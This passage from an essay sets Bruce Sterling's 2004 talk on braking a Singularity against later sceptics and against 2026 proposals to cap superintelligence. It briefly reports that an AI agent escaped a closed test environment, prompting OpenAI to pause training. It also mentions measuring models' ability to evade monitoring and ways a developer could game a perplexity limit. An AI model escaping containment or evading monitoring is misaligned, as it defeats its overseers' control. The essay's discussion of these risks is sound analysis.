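Commerce has not slowed the research as a whole. In *Three Observations*, an essay of February 2025, Altman wrote that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. If one step up in intelligence takes ten times the resources, then each later step takes ten times as much as the one before. A university department would soon have to stop, but a company can continue for as long as it expects each step to earn more than it costs. Altman claimed that the value of each step rises even faster than the cost, so he saw "no reason for exponentially increasing investment to stop in the near future". He is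 not a neutral source, because he runs a company that needs the investment, but investors have supplied enormous sums for the very work that Sterling hoped commerce would make unattractive.

### World government after a disaster

In Sterling's harshest scenario for slowing a Singularity, one of its technologies levels a few cities, and the world could then "bounce into world government". The new authorities would watch everyone closely and crack down on any suspect technology and its developers. Sterling said this policy would be popular because most societies already disliked science. He acted out the arrest: "Into the steel cage, Mr. Singularity." The prisoner would stay in Guantánamo until he informed on his friends, who would join him there.

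His audience would have recognised the language. The United States had been holding terrorism suspects at Guantánamo Bay since 2002, and Sterling's lines about bringing people to justice echo President George W. Bush's speeches after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Sterling was describing what frightened governments do, and does not seem to have been recommending it. He then said the response might be less fierce, with benevolent non-governmental organisations carrying it out.

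This brake answers Vinge's strongest argument, that any government which forbids an advance hands it to a rival, because a world government has no rivals. But the harm is appalling even if the brake works. Cities have to be destroyed first, innocent researchers go to prison, and the rulers acquire powers they may never give up. The rulers would also have good reason to keep the forbidden technology for themselves, since intelligent machines would be extremely useful for surveillance.

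It could also fail at the first step. The atomic bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in 1945 led to an arms race rather than a world government. If a Singularity is as sudden and irrevocable as its proponents expect, there may be no time to react after the first disaster. Believers would also be hard to round up today, because some of them run companies that governments depend on.

### The limits proposed in 2026

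On 30 November 2026, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed their own brake on AI, which would limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and that a developer would have to show it had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do.

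In Altman's gentle singularity, solving alignment was the first task, but he and Brockman now warned that alignment might not be enough. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes their reason: even if AI is perfectly aligned, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control".

The proposal is closest to Sterling's prize for restraint, because it relies on developers to regulate themselves. Developers would give up less than under relinquishment, since they would only postpone the next step. The proposal also accounts for the competition that undermined Sterling's commercial brake. After an AI agent escaped from a closed test environment, OpenAI paused training and testing of its strongest models in September, which it says it did "at a real competitive cost". Under shared limits, all the companies would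 share that disadvantage.

But Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that ignored it. Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, called their proposal a fancy "way of saying there are no limits". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had published ideas for legislation a few hours earlier. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists among them a speed limit on AI that improves itself and outside evaluators who work inside the companies with employee-like access. This is a mild version of the surveillance Sterling described.

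Any such limit needs a measure of intelligence, a term Sterling had called undefined. OpenAI favours perplexity, a score of how badly a model predicts text. A model that gives the correct next word a one-in-ten chance every time has a perplexity of 10, and better models score lower. Perplexity measures only the result of pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and not the later stage of reinforcement learning, in which developers use rewards to teach it tasks such as programming.

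Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's figures, but found three drawbacks in the measure. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report, gives his examples. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicts text better than its o3, but Anthropic's internal score of overall capability is 137 for GPT-4.5 and 149 for o3. A limit on perplexity would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5, the weaker model, first.

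Kaplan's second objection was that a developer could make the score worse without making the model weaker. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) made the same point in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, noting that a very capable model could do without the letter Z. If a developer trains the model with a perplexity of 10 to give one word in every hundred a one-in-a-billion chance, its perplexity rises to about 12, although it predicts the other 99 words as well as before. They still thought the limit would be good, though less good than other ways of slowing AI.

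Kaplan also feared that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions. He suggested also tracking a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. Those additions would make the limit much harder to avoid, but someone would still have to enforce it.

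### "A process not a destination"

Sterling ended by discussing people's attitude to time. "The loss of the future is becoming acute," he said. Speaking less than three years after the attacks of September 2001, he said the most effective political actors on the planet were suicide bombers, who did not want to get up and face another day. He thought people needed "a motivating vision of what comes next" and the knowledge that more would happen after that.

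This explains his impatience with both the passive believers and the terrified ones. Sterling told the foundation's audience that the future is "a process not a destination", but both groups had picked a date after which nothing they did would matter, whether they expected heaven or catastrophe. For the same reason, he imagined repeated Singularities happening to people who found them banal. His view is easier to hold if humanity survives each one, which no attitude to time can guarantee. But it does give people a reason to build ways of slowing a Singularity, because these are useful only to people who expect life to go on.

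## How does the talk compare with other sceptical responses, including Sterling's own later ones?

Some sceptics about the Singularity doubt that anyone can build superhuman intelligence. Others accept that it is possible but doubt that it would come fast, that anyone would pay for it, or that the people living through it would notice a break in history. Sterling relied mostly on the last two doubts. He thought the Singularity had no business model, and that people who lived through one would find most of their lives banal. He also made fun of infinite speed, but in Brand's account he never argued that a superhuman machine was impossible.

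### Bad software

Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and pioneer of virtual reality, did doubt that anyone could build one, and explained why in *One Half a Manifesto* (2000), an essay for Edge. Sterling commented on it there, as did Brand, the philosopher Daniel Dennett and the historian of technology George Dyson, so Sterling knew the essay long before his own talk.

Lanier called his opponents "cybernetic totalists". They believed that people are only patterns of information, and many expected computers to overwhelm humanity, perhaps around 2020. Lanier objected that somebody would have to write the software that started the process, and that people had shown no sign of being able to. Hardware doubled in speed about every year and a half, while programs became slower and more bloated.

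Lanier gave his own laptop as an example. Ten years earlier, a program had needed about an hour to index his files for searching. His new laptop was far faster but took all night. One reason is that the work often grows faster than the data. Suppose the number of steps in a task is proportional to the square of the number of files. A computer that is ten times as fast but holds ten times as many files then has 100 times as much work and takes ten times as long. Lanier added that large programs are brittle, and that programmers must make each new piece fit older code written for another purpose.

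Some of Lanier's colleagues hoped that software would learn to improve itself. In one version of this hope, a neural network running on ever faster computers grows so large that it has an insight and rewrites its own operating system. He replied that in every known case, things that can change fast can't change very much. Germs quickly evolve resistance to a drug, but would need a very long time to evolve into owls.

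Lanier's view was reasonable in 2000, but later developments have counted against it. Developers never learned to write intelligence by hand, but they found that neural networks trained on enormous amounts of data became more capable as computing power grew, which is close to the hope Lanier had dismissed. These systems now write software, and METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests that they are speeding up the design of their successors.

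Willard McCarty quoted two early replies to Lanier in *cybernetic totalism, creative error and Sirens' voices* (2000), a post to an academic discussion group. Dyson welcomed bad code because he thought computers that tolerate errors could evolve as living things do. Dennett asked whether Lanier thought the totalists' dream was impossible, or dangerous because they might achieve it. Dennett suggested that Lanier could consistently believe both that the dream was impossible and that people who pursued it would create something else evil.

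Dennett's question applies equally to Sterling, and Dennett's suggested answer fits Sterling's fear of industrialized thinking. Lanier himself feared that if software stayed bad, biotechnology would stay expensive and only the very rich could afford to stop ageing.

Lanier and Sterling agreed most about believers in the Singularity. Lanier held that individuals are responsible for what technology does, and that treating it as autonomous was "the ultimate self-fulfilling prophecy". Sterling complained that believers treated a smooth curve as a substitute for politics. In a passage from a later book, posted on the bookseller Powell's site, Lanier compares the Singularity with the Rapture, as Sterling had. He warns that people who expect either one soon may stop trying to fix the problems of this life, and that engineers may stop designing technology to serve people.

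### Vinge's futures without a Singularity

Vinge took the software problem seriously. In his 2007 talk for the Long Now Foundation, *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, he still considered a Singularity the most likely outcome short of a catastrophe. But he also described a possible future, the "Age of Failed Dreams", in which nobody ever works out how to "do the software".

In this future, companies and governments start huge projects to exploit more powerful computers, and the projects fail so badly that no amount of money can hide it. Customers stop asking for better chips, so manufacturers slow down and research into new materials stagnates. Computing power levels off even though engineers have not reached any physical limit. In 2040, elderly nerds wander around old people's homes asking where the Singularity is.

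Lanier had imagined hardware improving for decades while software stayed mediocre. Vinge saw that hardware makers need customers whose software can use the new machines. Vinge's version is easier to test, because demand for computers should fall if software fails. So far demand has grown instead, with AI companies wanting ever more computing power.

Vinge did not think a world without a Singularity would be safe. In his scenario "A Return to MADness", environmental stress drives countries back into a nuclear stand-off, and one "bad afternoon" destroys civilisation. In "The Golden Age", the population settles at around 3 billion and education makes people wiser and more tolerant. He thought "The Wheel of Time" was more probable than either. In that scenario, disasters and recoveries alternate, and archaeologists become heroes because they can recover lost tools.

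Vinge's main remedy was to build self-sufficient settlements away from Earth, so that one disaster could not wipe out humanity. This would require the cost of reaching orbit, then $5,000 to $10,000 a kilogram, to fall at least tenfold. Sterling had said that people needed a vision of what comes next, and Vinge, whose idea he had mocked, offered several.

Vinge was less reassuring about what would happen if the Singularity did come. He expected superhuman machines to be wise enough to keep humanity as a backup. But according to the foundation's summary of *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, he answered "About four hours" when somebody asked how long machines would be clever enough to exterminate people but not yet wise enough to spare them.

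### Machines without a self

Like Sterling, the British writer Charles Stross had used the Singularity in fiction, and readers of his novel *Accelerando* assumed he believed in it. He corrected them in *Three arguments against the singularity* (2011), which he summarised as "Santa Claus doesn't exist."

Stross reasoned that engineers were unlikely to build a machine as intelligent as a person, which they would have to do before they could build a superintelligent one. Human intelligence evolved to help a primate survive, and it comes with laziness, unstable moods and motives of its own, which nobody wants in a machine they have paid for. Engineers would rather build machines that treat their owners' needs as their own. In *Three arguments against the singularity*, reprinted on the programming site CodeProject, Stross says that such a machine would be no more likely to raise its own intelligence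 and adopt new motives than your right hand is to grow a motorcycle and ride away, though it might harm its owner by accident.

He gave less space to uploading (copying a mind into a computer) and to the idea that we already live in a simulation. He thought that uploading might be possible but would cause fierce religious arguments, and that nobody could test the simulation idea. He forecast a world of "increasingly solicitous machines" and no intelligence explosion, fast or slow. Boing Boing's *Skeptical take on Singularity* (2011) quotes this forecast.

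Stross admitted that he could not prove a sudden take-off would never happen. The economist Robin Hanson quoted this admission in *Stross on Singularity* and was pleased that Stross had linked to one of Hanson's posts. That post parodied the intelligence explosion by replacing "intelligence" with "betterness". In the parody, someone with a good theory of betterness could get better at getting better, and would soon improve everything. Sterling had also complained about undefined words, but Hanson's version shows more clearly how using a single word for many different abilities makes it seem obvious that they will all improve together.

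Ramez Naam, another science fiction writer, also argued from incentives. In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, which began as a post on Stross's blog, he wrote that very little work on strong AI (machines with general intelligence like ours) was under way because few people had a reason to do it.

Stross's argument improves on Sterling's line about the missing business model by asking who would pay for a machine with a will of its own, rather than who would pay for a cataclysm. Companies do prefer obedient machines, but a machine doesn't need a will of its own to take part in an intelligence explosion. AI companies ask their models to help with AI research, and the models help because that is the task they are given.

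### "Normal" technology

By 2025, few people could argue that nobody wanted to pay for AI. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued instead that its effects would be large but would take decades. They reject the idea of a fast take-off, and their examples of "normal" technologies include electricity and the internet.

Narayanan's slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, divide the process into stages. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model, and companies turn it into a product, such as an AI code editor. A few people then try the product, perhaps to make simple apps. Large numbers of people and organisations change how they work only later. Each stage has its own speed limit, so faster invention doesn't speed up the later stages equally.

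Their main precedent is the electrification of factories. Many owners at first replaced a central steam engine with a large electric motor and gained little. They gained much more when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the flow of work, but this took decades because they had to build new factories and retrain their workers. Electrification is a much better example of absorption than Sterling's atomic bomb or LSD, because it shows what people have to change and why it takes so long.

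Like Sterling, Narayanan and Kapoor object to the central concept. They call superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized", a phrase that Stephens quotes in *AI as Normal Technology*, a blog post about their essay. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi made a related complaint in *AI as Social Technology* (2026), that people who speculate about artificial general intelligence treat it less as a technology than as a kind of alchemy that will dissolve human institutions.

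A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum questioned the word "normal" in *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?*, after reading an interview in which Narayanan apparently described a fairly near future where chief executives could leave most or all of their big decisions to AI systems. The objection is fair, because an executive who routinely approves whatever the machine recommends is in charge only on paper, however many decades the change took. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, accepts that AI may spread slowly but argues that the original essay understates what AI will do.

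Narayanan and Kapoor addressed some of the confusion in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), explaining that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. They also compared their view with the *AI 2027* scenario. They renamed their newsletter, *AI Snake Oil*, after their original essay and planned to finish a book on the subject in late 2026.

### "A glut of technical riches"

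Sterling had made a similar argument in 2004. Vinge expected a "glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed" if the Singularity never came. In Brand's account of the talk, Sterling said that this phrase described the present.

The figures for 2026 look like a glut too. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) cites Census Bureau survey data showing that only a quarter of American businesses use AI, although more than 60% of computing and publishing firms do. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit was unchanged at 37%. Neither figure measures how much users gain. A firm that uses AI once every two weeks can count as a user, and a company whose gains have tripled still counts once among the 37%.

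Demirer, Musolff and Yang measured output more directly. They found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Downloads did not rise to match. At the upper end, programmers did more than twice as much coding per release (2.8 times the coding for 1.3 times the releases).

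This gap does not show that the AI is weak. Imagine a team that needs ten weeks for each release, three for writing code and seven for deciding what to build, testing it and getting approval. AI speeds up only the coding:

| Speed of coding | Weeks per release | Increase in releases |
|---|---|---|
| As before | 10 | none |
| 3 times as fast | 8 | 25% |
| 10 times as fast | 7.3 | 37% |
| 100 times as fast | 7.03 | 42% |

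An AI that codes 100 times as fast is far more capable than one that codes three times as fast, but someone who counted only releases would see a fairly small difference, because each release still needs the seven weeks of other work. The same applies to a whole economy, in which managers, regulators and customers all take time to adjust.

An intelligence explosion doesn't have to wait for the water mains or the rest of the economy to change, because researchers in AI companies can start using a new model long before most other businesses do. Slow adoption elsewhere could restrain these companies by limiting their revenue, but it hasn't yet. They also face other bottlenecks, such as the supply of chips and the time experiments take, but a survey of ordinary businesses provides little information about those.

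Sterling's use of Vinge's sentence has another weakness. People should expect a glut of unabsorbed technology if the Singularity never comes, but also if it is close. In his 2007 notes, Vinge quoted "Edelson's Law", which holds that the number of important insights people are failing to make grows exponentially. He blamed technical progress that was too fast for human minds to keep up with, and thought slower progress might let people catch up. So the glut Sterling saw in 2004, like the one in 2026, could just as well be a sign of acceleration.

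### Sterling's carnival and hangover

Sterling returned to the subject when chatbots became popular. In *It's Here!* (2023), an essay for Newsweek, he wrote that he had seen many computer crazes but that this one was "sheer Mardi Gras". He advised readers to enjoy the carnival, knowing that Lent was coming with "all its penance and remorse". In its introduction, the magazine predicted disillusionment, regret and "new monsters of our own creation".

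He was especially interested in the folklore. One of his examples was Roko's Basilisk, which he described as a malignant AI that travels back in time to kill anyone who obstructs the building of AI. In the original thought experiment, the machine punishes people who knew it might exist and did not help create it, and it does not travel in time. Sterling did not take either threat literally. He thought that even highly technical people need monsters to help them learn how to feel about something new. This explanation was more sympathetic than his 2004 talk, which treated fear of the Singularity as a fashion that would pass.

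The hangover has not hurt the industry's revenue, but it soon hurt the reputation of what AI produces. Sterling discussed "slop", the common name for worthless AI-generated material, in January 2025 in *State of the World 2025*, part of an annual discussion he hosts with the writer Jon Lebkowsky on the WELL, an online community. He said that before the 2020s he had never thought people were likely to see the output of advanced AI that way.

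Sterling blamed business for slop and did not think it was inherent in AI. He pointed out that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had not won a Nobel Prize for slop, and said that the machine translations he often read were sometimes wrong but never sloppy. He thought the worst slop was made to attract web crawlers, with no human reader in mind. In 2004 he had suggested that commerce might destroy the prestige of science. Commerce has since damaged the prestige of AI-generated writing and pictures, but companies have still built stronger models.

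A year later, programmers Sterling respected were using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and some told him that they had "godlike powers now". In *State of the World 2026 with Bruce Sterling and Jon Lebkowsky*, he compared the mood to the LSD parties that the novelist Ken Kesey held in the 1960s. "I wouldn't believe that the acid is 'godlike,'" he wrote. "I'm ready to believe that it's like acid."

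Sterling had already used LSD as an example in 2004. But LSD left its users with little more than their memories, whereas a programming agent leaves behind working software that other people can test and use, including software for building the next agent.

Two days later, on 14 January, Sterling admitted in the same discussion with Lebkowsky that he had been surprised. He had expected the world's population to shrink, and thought he had some idea of what that would be like, but he "didn't anticipate at all" a flood of person-like machines that could hear, talk, see, translate and make jokes. He called them "artificial people-putty", which a society could push into its cracks when "there's nobody born next door".

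Sterling called the new machines statistical parrots and "not remotely human", so he could still defend the claim in his 2013 Edge essay that self-aware machines were no closer. But he had missed how much a machine could do without being self-aware, a point Dvorsky had made to him at the time. He still did not predict a Singularity. He thought the trend was so strange that it felt like "a collective hallucination", from which people might one day wake up.

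On 16 January he turned to his own profession. Cheap paperback novels had nearly disappeared in the United States, and language models were so full of science fiction that they could produce quite a good parody of Bruce Sterling. He called this "disruption as lived experience". He did not believe he was living through a Singularity, but he did not find the new machines banal.
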